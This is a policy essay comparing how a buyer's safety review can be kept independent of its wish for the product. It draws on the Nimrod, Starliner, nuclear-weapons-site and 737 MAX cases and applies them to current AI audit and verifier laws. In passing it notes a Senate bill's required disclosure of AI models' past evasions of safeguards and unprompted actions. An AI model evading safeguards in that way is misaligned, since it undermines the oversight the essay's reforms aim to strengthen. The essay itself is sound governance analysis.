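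Charles Haddon-Cave made 90 recommendations in his review of the 2006 Nimrod crash. In December 2009 the defence secretary, Bob Ainsworth, told Parliament how the government was carrying them out, focusing on a new military aviation authority, changes to airworthiness management, and the ministry's relationship with industry (UK Parliament, *Defence Secretary makes Nimrod review statement*, 2009). The Military Aviation Authority started work in April 2010. Its staff set the rules for military flying and check compliance, and they don't answer to the teams that buy and support the aircraft. Both groups still answer to the defence secretary, so the separation is inside one ministry.

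It is hard to tell whether the change worked. The air force retired its remaining aircraft of XV230's type in March 2010, so the new authority never had to judge the safety case that had failed. Fatal accidents in military aircraft are rare, and Britain has since changed its fleet and its operations. A lower accident count after 2010 could come from any of those changes. A record of the safety cases that the authority sent back over a project team's objections would be better evidence.

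### Starliner: NASA buys a service and certifies the spacecraft

In 2014 NASA gave Boeing a $4.2 billion contract and SpaceX a $2.6 billion contract to develop spacecraft that would carry astronauts to the International Space Station. The prices were fixed, so each company had to pay most extra costs itself. SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* (2026) explains that NASA wanted two spacecraft so that it could still use one if the other was late or grounded. NASA also decided whether each spacecraft was safe enough for its crews.

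NASA had a strong reason to be careful because its own astronauts would be on board. If a buyer's exposure to failure were enough to keep its review honest, it should have been enough here.

Boeing's Starliner took off with two astronauts, Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams, on June 5, 2024. As it approached the International Space Station, five thrusters failed and the spacecraft temporarily lost full control of its movement. It could not move forward to dock until the crew and controllers recovered four of the five. NASA had planned a flight of 8 to 14 days but kept Starliner at the station for three months, sent it home empty in September, and brought the astronauts back on a SpaceX craft in March 2025. During Starliner's descent another thruster failed, leaving a single backup for one axis of control. If that backup had also failed with a crew on board, the crew would have died.

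NASA knew before the crewed flight that the thrusters had problems. Some had failed on each uncrewed test flight, in 2019 and 2022, and tests before the 2019 flight had shown that they might exceed the temperatures for which engineers had qualified them. NASA's investigators wrote that managers accepted the risk for the crewed flight without resolving this problem, and so mischaracterized how serious it was. The Space Review's *We failed them* (2026) describes their 312-page report in detail.

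According to *NASA designates botched Boeing Starliner test flight a 'Type A mishap'* (Wattles, 2026), NASA first let the Commercial Crew Program, the office that manages Starliner, investigate itself. The buyer's own program therefore had to decide whether it had approved the spacecraft too easily. In February 2025 NASA appointed an independent team, which drew on 66 interviews for its findings about the organization. The team finished its report in November 2025, and NASA published a redacted version in February 2026.

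### What the investigators found about pressure

The team named three root causes:

- NASA's hands-off approach to the contract, which left it with too little data and knowledge about the spacecraft;
- poor systems engineering at Boeing, which left the thrusters operating outside their qualified range;
- a culture in the Commercial Crew Program that wanted two successful providers and accepted more risk to get them.

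The last of these is an institutional conflict of interest in almost the sense used here. SpaceQ's *Starliner report investigation reveals thruster flaws and schedule pressure* (2026) quotes the report's description of a program culture that "prioritized provider success over technical rigor". NASA (2026) accepted in a news release that the goal of having two providers had influenced engineering and operational decisions, especially during and immediately after the flight. NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, said witness statements routinely reflected a belief that the program's managers could succeed only if Starliner launched.

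Schedule pressure was a separate problem, though it worked in the same direction. Over the five years before the crewed flight, the program spent 41 months within six months of a planned launch. Each delay was short, so the next launch always seemed close. The investigators concluded that this caused stress and fatigue, damaged trust, and restricted work to reduce risk. A thruster redesign that takes a year, for example, doesn't fit into a schedule with a launch in six months. Michigan Public (2026) reported that Isaacman counted more than 30 launch attempts and spoke of "cumulative schedule pressure and decision fatigue".

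Some interviewees also felt that NASA had to prove the spacecraft unsafe, when Boeing should have had to prove it safe. When evidence is thin, such as when engineers can't explain a thruster failure, a reviewer who requires proof of danger will approve a spacecraft that one who requires proof of safety would refuse. A buyer can therefore relax its review by shifting the burden of proof, without changing any written requirement.

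NASA also lacked the knowledge to challenge Boeing effectively. Isaacman said NASA's limited role in development had left it without the understanding "required to confidently certify a human-rated spacecraft". Aghion and Tirole distinguish the right to decide from effective control. NASA had the right to refuse Starliner, but its control was limited because it depended on Boeing for much of what it knew. An agency is in a similar position if it buys access to an AI model as a service and sees only what the developer chooses to share.

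These findings deserve some caution. The witnesses were looking back on a flight that had gone badly, and many had argued bitterly over it at the time. NASA chose the investigators and withheld parts of the report at Boeing's request. Isaacman had flown twice on SpaceX's Crew Dragon before he joined NASA, and his predecessors had made the decisions he criticized. But the investigators finished their work before he took office, and their conclusions reflect badly on NASA as well as Boeing. Boeing did not dispute the findings and said it had already made changes in line with them.

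### A refusal in orbit, and a separate line that already existed

After Starliner's thrusters failed, NASA decided not to bring the astronauts home on the spacecraft, even though this embarrassed its supplier and extended their stay in space by months. The investigators found that the discussions were mainly about crew safety, even though people behaved badly in them.

NASA could make that refusal because a second supplier's spacecraft, Crew Dragon, gave the astronauts another way home. This reduced *S*, the loss from refusing, in the threshold formula. Before the launch, however, NASA's wish to keep two suppliers had increased *S*, because refusing Starliner might have left it with only one. An agency with several AI suppliers can face the same problem, since a spare supplier reduces the loss from refusing only if the agency is willing to lose one of them.

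NASA already had something like Britain's remedy. After the space shuttle *Columbia* broke up in 2003, investigators recommended an independent technical authority to control safety requirements and any waivers from them. NASA then gave senior engineering and safety officials a chain of command outside the programs. This did not prevent Starliner's launch in June 2024, though it may have helped the spacecraft's critics win the argument about its return flight. The officials still reported to the same administrator as the program, and the hands-off contract limited the data available to them too.

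The repair is still in progress. In November 2025 NASA changed the contract to make Starliner's next flight cargo-only, followed by three crewed flights and options for two more. Isaacman promised that no crew would fly until engineers had understood and corrected the causes of the failures and fully qualified the propulsion system. He also promised "leadership accountability" but gave few details.

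In September 2026, NASA (2026) and Boeing announced that they would add crewed missions and certify a new rocket for the program. An uncrewed test will come first, and a crewed flight is planned by 2028. Before anyone has seen whether the repairs work, the added missions give NASA another reason to want the spacecraft to succeed. Isaacman reasonably argues that America benefits from having several ways to reach orbit, but The Space Review noted that the investigators had blamed the extra risk on that same goal. The uncrewed test will be a good check on the thrusters, but it won't show whether NASA's managers would now refuse a spacecraft they badly wanted.

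### Nuclear weapons sites: advice the buyer can ignore

The US Energy Department pays contractors to run the laboratories and plants that make and maintain nuclear weapons. Under federal regulation 10 CFR 830, the contractor analyzes what could go wrong at a nuclear facility and sets out the controls that will prevent or limit an accident. The department then decides whether to approve the analysis. It also sets production goals for the same sites, so it has a strong interest in keeping them running.

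Congress added an outside adviser, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. The president appoints its five members. By law the energy secretary must give the Board prompt access to the facilities, people and information it considers necessary. The Board can demand reports and make formal recommendations, but it can't shut down a plant or reject a safety analysis.

The department's response to a 2019 recommendation shows how weak that position is. The Board recommended better protection against accidents at the Savannah River Site's tritium plant, where a fire after an earthquake, for example, could expose nearby workers to large radiation doses. The department rejected the recommendation. The Board then asked for an annual report on safety improvements, and the department missed the April 2026 deadline for that as well.

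Still, advice may have worked reasonably well for a long time. The Board says the department and its contractors cooperated fully for most of the past three decades. Several years ago they disagreed over access, and Congress told the Board and the department to negotiate an agreement, which they completed in 2022. The disputes of 2025 and 2026 tested both that agreement and the Board's legal rights.

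### An adviser with one member

The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) needs three members to make formal decisions, and it lost that quorum in early 2025. Shetty (2025), in *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk*, reports that it had two members from January until October, when the acting chairman's term ended. That left Patricia Lee as the only member, with a term that runs until October 2027, according to Nuclear News' *DNFSB's Summers ends board tenure, extending agency's loss of quorum* (2025).

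Congress had contributed to the problem. A 2020 defense law stopped most members from staying on after their terms expired, as GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025) explains, so a seat can now become empty before the president and Senate agree on a replacement. According to The Spokesman-Review, GAO also warned that a year without a quorum would leave the Board able to offer only "nonbinding advice". A formal recommendation doesn't bind the department either, but the department must answer it.

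A president who dislikes an advisory board can therefore leave its seats empty, which has much the same effect as abolishing it or dismissing its members. The published record doesn't show whether the vacancies were deliberate, since appointments often lag for ordinary political reasons.

The Board's staff went on working, but they found it harder to get information. In January 2026, DNFSB (2026) told Congress that the department had not formally denied any request in the previous six months, though it had been slow to respond. Senior department officials then issued a memorandum on March 10 about dealing with the Board. By DNFSB (2026)'s next report, on July 10, the Board was describing the most significant access problems in its history and listing eight explicit denials. They included

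- a regular call in which the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the department responsible for warheads, discusses safety with its sites;
- weekly reports from the Y-12 weapons plant;
- planning meetings on infrastructure that the Board's staff had attended for ten years;
- the technical reviews behind two permanent exemptions from safety requirements in 10 CFR 830 at the Pantex weapons plant.

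The department also didn't answer a request for the draft of a plan to speed up production of plutonium pits, the cores of nuclear weapons. The team behind the plan was told to look at reducing safety requirements and reconsidering the controls that prevent an accidental nuclear chain reaction. Access problems stopped the Board from reviewing electrical testers at Pantex that workers rely on to protect nuclear explosives from stray electricity.

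The department's staff gave several reasons, calling some documents preliminary or internal and saying that certain meetings mostly concerned facilities outside the Board's authority. Some department officials also argued that the Board's lack of a quorum excused them from responding. DNFSB (2026) replied in an April letter that the law makes no such exception.

Officials need some privacy to discuss unfinished plans, and people may be less frank if a watchdog attends every meeting. The argument for privacy is much weaker for the Pantex exemptions, because NNSA had already approved them and they permanently release two projects from basic nuclear safety rules. The Board wanted to see the technical reasons for the exemptions. An outside reviewer needs those reasons to judge whether an approval was sound.

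Most of this account comes from the Board, which has an interest in defending its role. ExchangeMonitor's *DOE still restricting access to DNFSB, board says* (2026) also attributes the complaints to the Board. The energy secretary had not answered the April letter by July, so the department's public case consists mainly of the short explanations its staff gave for individual denials. Nobody has shown that either exemption was unsafe or that the dispute caused an accident. The dispute does show that the 2022 agreement could not preserve the Board's access to information once senior officials decided to restrict it.

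One part of the Board's design that worked was the legal requirement to tell Congress every six months about each written request for information that the secretary has denied. The denials became public as a result, even though only one member remained. The Commerce Department's AI testing center had no comparable duty to publish when the administration told it to stop. A legal requirement to report refused access would be easy to add for any body that reviews government AI, and it would not reveal the contents of a classified test.

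### Boeing 737 MAX: the regulator's representatives on the company payroll

The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. On October 29, 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. Less than five months later, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed, killing 157. In both cases a faulty sensor had triggered MCAS, software that automatically pushed the plane's nose down and that most pilots did not know existed.

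The FAA doesn't have enough staff to check every part of an aircraft, so the law lets it delegate some of the work. The FAA authorizes a manufacturer to set up a unit of its own employees, whom the FAA called authorized representatives at the time. These employees inspect designs and test results and decide for the FAA whether the designs and results comply with the rules. The FAA remains responsible for the certificate and is supposed to keep the riskiest or most novel items for itself.

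The FAA delegated a growing share of certification tasks during the 737 MAX program. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the agency delegated 28 of 87 tasks (about a third) in 2013 and had delegated 79 of 91 (87%) by November 2016.

Boeing's representatives knew things about MCAS that the FAA needed to know. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and he found the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots will react within four seconds. Four representatives knew about the test, and investigators found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. In 2013, a representative agreed with a plan to present MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it a new function might lead to more certification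 work and pilot training.

Other Boeing representatives raised concerns, but only inside the company. In 2015 a representative asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, and in 2016 a representative questioned whether pilots could cope if MCAS activated repeatedly. Both problems contributed to the crashes. Boeing's representatives did not tell the FAA about either one, and the rules did not always require them to pass on what they knew.

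In March 2016, Boeing managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power over the plane at low speed. Hours later, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not learn of the redesign until after the first crash. Investigators could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the two steps.

### Pressure on the representatives, and on the FAA

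Boeing, which employed the representatives, was rushing to compete with a new Airbus model, and the program's managers kept a countdown clock in their conference room. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of the representatives who responded said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

The survey doesn't show how many of those who reported pressure changed a decision, and people under pressure may have been more likely to answer. Even so, 39% is high for people who were supposed to be acting for a regulator. These representatives resemble vendor-paid assessors but have more to lose, because they depend on a single company for pay, promotion and future assignments, while an assessor who annoys one client can find another.

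The FAA itself also came under pressure. Its managers sided with Boeing against their own technical experts on rudder cables in the 737 MAX and lightning protection in the 787. In a draft survey from February 2020, 56% of employees in the FAA's certification service said that outside influence on the agency was too strong and affecting safety. The FAA was not Boeing's customer, so moving AI certification away from the buyer would not by itself prevent such pressure.

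The House report may itself be biased, because Democratic staff wrote it for a committee that Democrats controlled, though its factual claims rest largely on Boeing and FAA documents and on recorded interviews. In January 2020, however, a committee appointed by the transportation secretary judged the system effective overall. Aviation authorities around the world also delegate certification work to manufacturers, because the manufacturers' engineers know the product best.

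Defenders of delegation can cite the safety record of US airlines, which had one passenger death between 2010 and 2018 while operating more than 10 million flights a year. This is good evidence that delegation can coexist with very safe flying, but it can't show whether the FAA was delegating the right tasks. The count also excludes foreign airlines, so it omits the 346 people who died on Lion Air and Ethiopian Airlines aircraft that the FAA had certified.

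### What Congress changed in 2020

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which changed what manufacturers must disclose and how they may treat the employees who act for the FAA.

Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about any system that can change an airliner's flight path without a command from the pilots. Before the FAA delegates approval of a critical design feature, it must check the company's assumptions about how pilots will react. The FAA must also approve the employees whom a manufacturer selects to act on the agency's behalf, and the law protects their right to speak to the agency directly. Supervisors at an airliner manufacturer can face civil penalties if they interfere with these employees' work.

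These rules directly address the failures described in the House report. Under them, Boeing would have had to disclose how MCAS worked and how it could fail, and a representative with doubts about the sensor would have had a clearer route to the FAA. However, the law still leaves the representatives on the company's payroll.

An expert panel created by the law examined how this was working at Boeing and reported in February 2024. It found that Boeing had reorganized the unit in a way that reduced the opportunities for interference, but that managers could still retaliate through salaries and the rankings that decide who is laid off first. These findings suggest a real but incomplete improvement. The best-known Boeing failure since the law passed, in which a fuselage panel blew out of a 737 MAX in January 2024 because workers had left out its bolts, was a manufacturing fault and provides little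 evidence about the new rules on design approval.

### Comparing the remedies

In each of the three aircraft and spacecraft programs, someone had the information the approver needed. BAE Systems knew how many hazards it had left open, engineers had seen Starliner's thrusters fail, and Boeing's representatives had questioned MCAS. Better testing might have revealed more, but it was more urgent to get existing doubts to someone able and willing to refuse approval.

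A separate chain of command lets a reviewer refuse approval without first persuading the people who want the product. Britain chose this arrangement after the Nimrod accident. NASA's experience shows two weaknesses in it. A separate technical authority needs its own access to data, and it and the program may still share a boss who wants the program to succeed. Carrigan's doubts about reorganizing agencies after disasters also apply, because a new structure is much easier to announce than to evaluate. For government AI, a technical authority inside the buying department could help decide whether a particular agency's system is reliable enough. It would be less convincing as the only protection for a safeguard that the department's own leaders want removed.

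An outside adviser costs less and leaves responsibility with the buyer, who can't later claim that someone else approved the product. The adviser can also examine embarrassing questions that nobody inside wants to raise. But its influence depends on information and publicity, and the Energy Department was able to restrict the information. Congress could make that harder by letting the adviser's members serve until their replacements arrive, and by delaying an exemption until the adviser has seen the technical reasons for it. The second change would give the adviser some power over timing, which would matter to a department in a hurry, but no veto.

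Protected delegates are most useful where the supplier's employees know far more than any outsider, as they do with the newest AI models. An engineer at a developer may know that a test was badly designed or that a safeguard fails in an unusual setting. Protection from retaliation helps that engineer speak, but Boeing's case suggests that the rules also have to define what a delegate must report. Otherwise, a delegate can stay silent without breaking any rule. Proposals to license private verifiers for AI would take reviewers off the developer's staff, but a verifier hired by the developer would still need a similar duty to report.

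A buyer's review could combine all of these. The developer's delegates would report doubts directly to a technical authority outside the purchasing office, with copies to an outside board. If the technical authority approved the product anyway, the board would know which doubts the authority had overlooked or chosen to accept. This would add paperwork and slow purchases, so it would make sense only for systems whose failure could seriously hurt people.

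## How AI laws and proposals divide buying from approving

By late 2026, California, Illinois, Connecticut and the European Union (EU) had laws on who may check an AI developer's safety work, and Congress was considering more. Most of these laws and bills deal with assessors who depend on a developer for money, but few mention agencies that want the product they are judging. They can be compared by who approves, who buys, who appoints and pays the reviewer, who can overrule the reviewer, and what the public can see.

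### Recusal law covers people, not agencies

The main US recusal law is a criminal statute, 18 U.S.C. 208. It bars federal executive-branch employees from taking part personally and substantially in a particular matter, such as a contract or an approval, when they know it will affect their own financial interests. The ban also covers the interests of a spouse, a minor child, a business partner, an organization the employee helps to run, and anyone the employee is negotiating with for a job. An offender can go to prison for up to a year, or up to five years if the violation was willful.

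The regulations under the statute allow an employee to hold up to $15,000 of a supplier's publicly traded stock and still review its product. They also exempt financial interests that arise from federal employment, so an official whose job is to roll out a product can lawfully judge whether it is safe.

A separate ethics rule, 5 CFR 2635.502, covers the appearance of bias. An employee should stay out of a case if a relative, household member, business contact or anyone the employee worked for in the past year is a party to it, and a reasonable person who knew the facts would therefore question the employee's impartiality. The agency may still let the employee take part if the government's interest in having that person outweighs the doubt about impartiality. An agency in a hurry for a product will highly value the staff who know it best, who may be the same people who chose it.

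The rule also invites employees to raise any other circumstance that might cast doubt on their impartiality. An official could report that the whole office is waiting for the supplier's chatbot, but the case would still go to a colleague in the same agency, who might have the same conflict.

Federal purchasing rules recognize organizational conflicts of interest only in contractors. The rules can stop a firm from evaluating its own products, and in 2022 Congress ordered regulators to strengthen them. No similar general rule stops an agency from evaluating a product it has already chosen.

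Congress could define some conflicts by officials' roles instead of their finances. Anyone who negotiated the contract, picked the product or must meet a target for its adoption would have to leave the review to someone else. This rule would be easy to apply because the agency already knows who did these jobs, but it would not change what their superiors want.

### California's order on its own vendors

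Executive Order N-5-26, which California's governor signed in March 2026, uses the state's buying power to demand safeguards from AI vendors. According to Ropes & Gray's *Newsom Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Vendor Certification and Procurement Framework* (2026), vendors would describe how they prevent harmful bias, violations of civil liberties such as unlawful surveillance, and illegal content such as child sexual abuse material. These harms fall mostly on people outside the contract, so a buyer has little reason of its own to look for them.

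The state's purchasing and technology departments had until late July to recommend how the certifications should work, and the governor decides whether to adopt their recommendations. His announcement, California Governor's Office's *As Trump rolls back protections, Governor Newsom signs first-of-its-kind executive order* (2026), presents vetting vendors and expanding AI in state services as one program. The State of California's order does not tell agencies to re-examine existing contracts, which cover the products they would find hardest to give up.

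The order also asks for rules that could suspend a vendor if a court has found that it unlawfully undermined privacy or civil liberties. A judge doesn't need the vendor's product, so a court finding is much more independent than a certificate from the purchasing department. But it is slow, because a lawsuit can take longer than an AI model stays in use.

The order also requires the state's chief information security officer to review federal decisions that label a company a supply-chain risk. If the officer finds a label improper, the departments will explain how state agencies can keep buying from that company. This review is a useful check on the kind of refusal Anthropic faced. But the officer works in the technology department, which helps spread AI tools among state employees, so California has its own reason to find that a popular supplier is safe.

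### Federal review close to the buyer

In June 2026 President Trump ordered a voluntary system for the government to examine the most capable AI models before their public release. He was apparently reacting to the models' cybersecurity risks, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). Developers can decline, but those hoping for federal contracts may not feel free to. This gives the government some leverage without a statute, but that leverage comes from the same purchases that give agencies a reason to want a favorable result. Outsiders now learn little from federal testing, because CAISSI stopped publishing its assessments in June.

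A bipartisan Senate bill would give the Pentagon more information about its suppliers. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, describes the proposal by Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand. It covers companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more, which would have to

- describe their security practices and who has access to a model's weights and training;
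- disclose suspected incidents, past evasions of safeguards and actions a model took without a prompt;
- certify at least every 90 days that this information is still accurate and complete;
- report national security incidents, such as the theft of model weights, within 72 hours of discovery;
- report serious vulnerabilities or worrying behavior within seven days of discovering that the problem is material.

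NASA could not judge Starliner confidently because it knew too little about the spacecraft. These duties would reduce that problem for AI. The 90-day certification also suits a product that changes several times a year better than a one-time approval. The seven-day deadline is weaker than it looks because it starts when a problem is found to be material, and the contractor will often make that judgment.

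The bill leaves the review with the customer, the Pentagon, which would receive the reports, judge them and decide whether to keep buying. It could use them to demand a repair, to excuse a flaw it can tolerate, or to press a supplier that has refused a contract term. Sending copies to the department's inspector general and to the armed services committees would cost almost nothing, and either could act on the reports without giving up a tool of its own.

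### Europe takes the choice away from the police's supplier

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, goes further than any of these US measures in separating a public customer from the reviewer. For certain high-risk systems, it relies on notified bodies, which are organizations authorized by a member state to assess products. Under Article 28, the national authority that authorizes these bodies must avoid conflicts of interest with them and may not sell consulting or carry out assessments in competition with them. The authority's staff who assess an applicant may not also decide whether to authorize it.

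Under Article 31, a notified body must be independent of the system's provider, the provider's competitors and any other "operator" with an economic interest in the system. Operators, as the Act defines them, include public authorities that use AI. But a police force that needs a face-recognition system for its work may have no *economic* interest in it, so the article may not cover the conflict that matters most here. The article also lets a notified body use a system it has assessed if the body needs it for its own operations.

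Under Article 43, a company that sells biometric systems can normally choose any notified body, unless police, immigration or asylum authorities, or the EU's own institutions, are going to use the system. In those cases, the market surveillance authority, which oversees AI products after they go on sale, acts as the notified body.

Article 74 determines which authority that is. For police systems, it must be the national data protection authority or another body with the same legal guarantees of independence. Its members serve for at least four years, may not take instructions, and can be removed only for serious misconduct or for no longer qualifying for the job. The authority has its own staff and a separate public budget. For EU institutions, the authority is the European Data Protection Supervisor. Article 70 requires all these authorities to act impartially and to have enough staff who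 understand AI.

This is close to full structural independence, and it applies where the customer is powerful and outsiders bear much of the harm. But it has several gaps.

- A provider of biometric systems that has fully applied the EU's technical standards may assess its own product and avoid the outside examiner, even if the police are the customer.
- Providers assess most other police tools themselves, such as software that estimates whether someone will reoffend.
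- The Act exempts systems that are only for military, defense or national security use, so a European version of the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic would fall outside it.
- In an emergency, police may start using an unassessed system and ask for permission afterwards. If the authority refuses, they must stop at once and discard the results.
- Companies register police and migration systems in a part of the EU database that the public can't see.

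The authority that assesses a police AI system also monitors it afterwards. If the authority later finds a fault, it may have to admit that its assessment was mistaken, which gives it a mild interest in not looking for faults. A second authority could do the later checks, but a small country may not have enough specialists to staff both.

The timetable creates a bigger problem, because police forces can spend years building their work around a system before an outside examiner sees it. The rules on notified bodies and national authorities have applied since August 2, 2025. The duties on high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law that took effect on July 27, 2026 postponed them to December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as biometrics, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Under the Act, systems that public authorities already use have until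 August 2, 2030 to comply. Refusing approval after years of use will be disruptive, although an examiner that doesn't use the system itself should feel less pressure to approve it.

### How licensed verifiers would work

Several American laws and bills assign the review to government-licensed private firms called independent verification organizations. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, developed the idea under the name "regulatory markets". AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes how the policy writer Dean Ball proposed a version called "private governance", which the nonprofit Fathom turned into model legislation.

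1. A public agency sets standards for verifiers, including rules on conflicts of interest, and licenses the firms that meet them.
2. A developer hires a licensed verifier and gives it access to staff, records and unredacted documents.
3. The verifier checks whether the developer follows its safety plan and, in stronger versions, whether the plan is good enough.
4. The verifier reports to the developer, and sometimes to the government, which can act on the findings or withdraw the license.

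California enacted a voluntary version on September 9, 2026, in two laws. AB 1405 requires everyone who sells audits of AI companies' compliance with state law to appear in a state registry from January 1, 2029. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that an auditor registers by supplying its qualifications, a description of its services and its operating procedure. Auditors may not evaluate their own earlier work, and for 12 months they may not assign anyone who had material responsibility for the subject at the audited company. They must keep reports for ten years.

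According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), an earlier version of the bill barred auditors from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit. The enacted law bars them from seeking or accepting one only while they are taking part in the audit. An auditor who hopes to work for a developer can therefore write a favorable report and apply for a job as soon as the audit ends.

SB 813 adds a higher tier of auditors, called independent verification organizations. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) requires the state's Government Operations Agency to designate them from among auditors with proven skill in assessing AI risks. The agency must consider whether a verifier has the technical staff for the job and is free of the developer's control. It must also write procedures for suspending verifiers over conflicts of interest, false statements, poor records or lapses in cybersecurity.

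The law does not require developers to hire an auditor. A developer that does may benefit in court, because an audit under the law's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from its model. An earlier version of the law would have shielded developers from liability. The enacted wording is better for outsiders because a court can still question the quality of the audit.

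A verifier in California must send the agency and the legislature an annual report on its methods, funding and governance, but the law doesn't require it to tell the state what it found at a particular developer. It could lawfully keep its doubts about a developer from the state, much as Boeing's representatives kept their doubts about the 737 MAX inside the company.

### The licensing office and the buyer

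The choice of agency also matters. The June version of SB 813 would have created a seven-member commission in the Business and Consumer Services Agency, which houses consumer protection regulators, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). The governor would have appointed most of the members, until the committee asked that the legislature get two seats. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that seven people could not know enough to set standards for every use of AI. The final law dropped the commission and gave the work to the Government Operations Agency.

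That agency also contains the state's purchasing and technology departments. California has therefore put the office that licenses verifiers under the same secretary as the offices that buy AI and promote its use, much as the General Services Administration houses FedRAMP. The conflict is less direct in California, because the agency approves verifiers rather than products, and SB 813 disclaims any endorsement of an AI system. It would become more direct if the state began to accept verifiers' reports when it buys AI, because the agency would then have a reason to keep a quick and lenient verifier on its list.

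Nine days after signing the laws, Governor Gavin Newsom sped them up with *Executive Order N-9-26* (California Governor's Office, 2026). The agency must now publish its criteria for verifiers by May 1, 2027 and take the main steps on the registry by December 1, 2027. He also asked for advice by November 16, 2026 on stronger measures, including verifiers stationed inside developers' laboratories and a "kill switch" that they would check regularly.

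Under one of the ideas, developers would have their safety plans verified against standards that a verification organization had found adequate. If a developer chooses the verifier, it in effect chooses the standard too. The state could avoid this by setting the minimum standard itself.

### Audits in Illinois and the bill in Congress

Illinois's SB 315 requires any developer of large models whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million to hire an outside auditor every year. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the auditor's report must include any material departure from the law's requirements, an assessment of internal controls, the audit's methods, and the auditors' own conflicts of interest. The attorney general and the state's emergency management agency can read the reports, and the developer must publish a high-level summary.

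The audit checks whether the developer complied with the law, which requires it to write a safety plan on certain subjects and then follow it. A clean report therefore mainly shows outsiders that the developer did what it promised. This is useful because a broken promise could otherwise stay hidden for years, but the audit would not cover a safeguard the developer had already dropped from the plan to please a customer.

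In Congress, the FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers that report to federal overseers. An earlier discussion draft would have required developers to retain verifiers twice a year to judge the adequacy of their safety plans as well as their compliance. The Commerce Department's testing center would have licensed the verifiers, received their results and referred cases to the attorney general. It would have published only aggregate findings, so the public could have learned what share of audits found serious problems but not which developers had them.

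A verifier that found a flaw in a product popular with federal agencies would also have relied for its license on an office under the same president as those agencies. Congress could reduce the risk by letting verifiers appeal the loss of a license in court and by requiring the center to send Congress each report.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, the president and six AI companies signed a one-page accord. Crowell & Moring describes four layers of control: each company monitors its models, an internal team and an outside auditor each check that the monitoring works, and an independent board committee receives the reports. The accord is voluntary, and its signers suggest only that it may make sense to turn the promises into law "over time".

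A board committee can remove an executive or stop a release, so it may act faster than an agency. But its members owe their first duty to the company and its shareholders. Harms to people outside the company affect them mainly through lawsuits, lost customers and new laws. The outside auditor checks whether the company's controls operate properly, which is a narrower question than whether they are enough.

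The companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards, so the suppliers would write the standards as well as hire the auditor. Crowell & Moring notes that such meetings may raise antitrust concerns. Having a public body write the standards, with the companies as advisers, would deal with both problems.

On October 4 the president also announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal AI policy and report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, or around the start of February 2027. One of its four leaders is Emil Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator in the dispute with Anthropic. The force does not approve products, but if it recommends how the government should review AI suppliers, a senior official of the department that buys from them will have helped write the recommendation.

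### Should developers choose their own referees?

Under the California and Illinois laws and the federal bill, the developer chooses and pays the reviewer. AI Frontiers calls this a key design flaw because it gives verifiers a financial reason to be lenient. Connecticut's pilot program, which will approve up to five verifiers, has a similar structure.

Supporters reply that the current alternative is often no outside review. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, said that the state can't expect industry to "grade its own homework", according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. Supporters also argue that private verifiers understand the technology better than agencies do, and that competition will keep their methods current. A government that did all the testing itself would have to hire the same scarce specialists on civil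 service pay.

The argument about skill is good, but a verifier can be skilled no matter who picks it. Competition is less reassuring, because verifiers will compete for developers' approval. Some developers will want a strict verifier whose report impresses customers and judges, while others will want a quick pass, and the law lets them choose either kind.

SB 813 limits fees to reasonable market rates and bans any payment that depends on the result. The ban removes the crudest incentive, but verifiers can still hope to be hired again next year, an incentive that Gujarat's factories could also offer their auditors. The bill also doesn't require the state to repeat a sample of the verifiers' tests.

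The small number of large developers makes the problem worse. Suppose six developers each hire one of five verifiers, and the verifiers have no other clients. If every verifier gets some work, four depend on a single client for all their income. The international ethics code for accountants treats dependence on one major audit client for more than 15% of a firm's fees as a threat to its independence. AI verifiers could also take on smaller companies, but the market for AI auditing is still young. In a letter the Assembly committee quotes, business groups called the industry "virtually non-existent".

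The groups used this to argue for clear professional standards before any mandate. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) adds the Business Software Alliance's objection that California was building its own auditing rules while national and international standards were still developing. OpenAI supported both laws. These objections are partly self-interested, but inexperienced auditors working to a vague standard could certify many unsound plans. It makes sense to start with the parts of a safety plan that a verifier can test, and to add judgments about adequacy as methods improve.

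### Paying assessors from a common fund

A clearinghouse would choose assessors instead of letting developers choose their own. Each developer would pay a fee into a fund, and the clearinghouse would assign a qualified assessor, pay the assessor from the fund, and have another team check some of the assessor's work. This follows the system that made Gujarat's auditors report more truthfully.

Anthropic suggested part of this in a policy framework released in June 2026, which proposed government funding or "pooled funding" so that evaluators would not depend on any one developer. Evaluators would see the unredacted risk report, publish a review of it, and state whether they disagreed with its main claims. Outsiders would learn far more from this than from a verdict of "approved". But developers would still choose which evaluators to engage, even if the funding was pooled. Anthropic would also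 be one of the companies under review.

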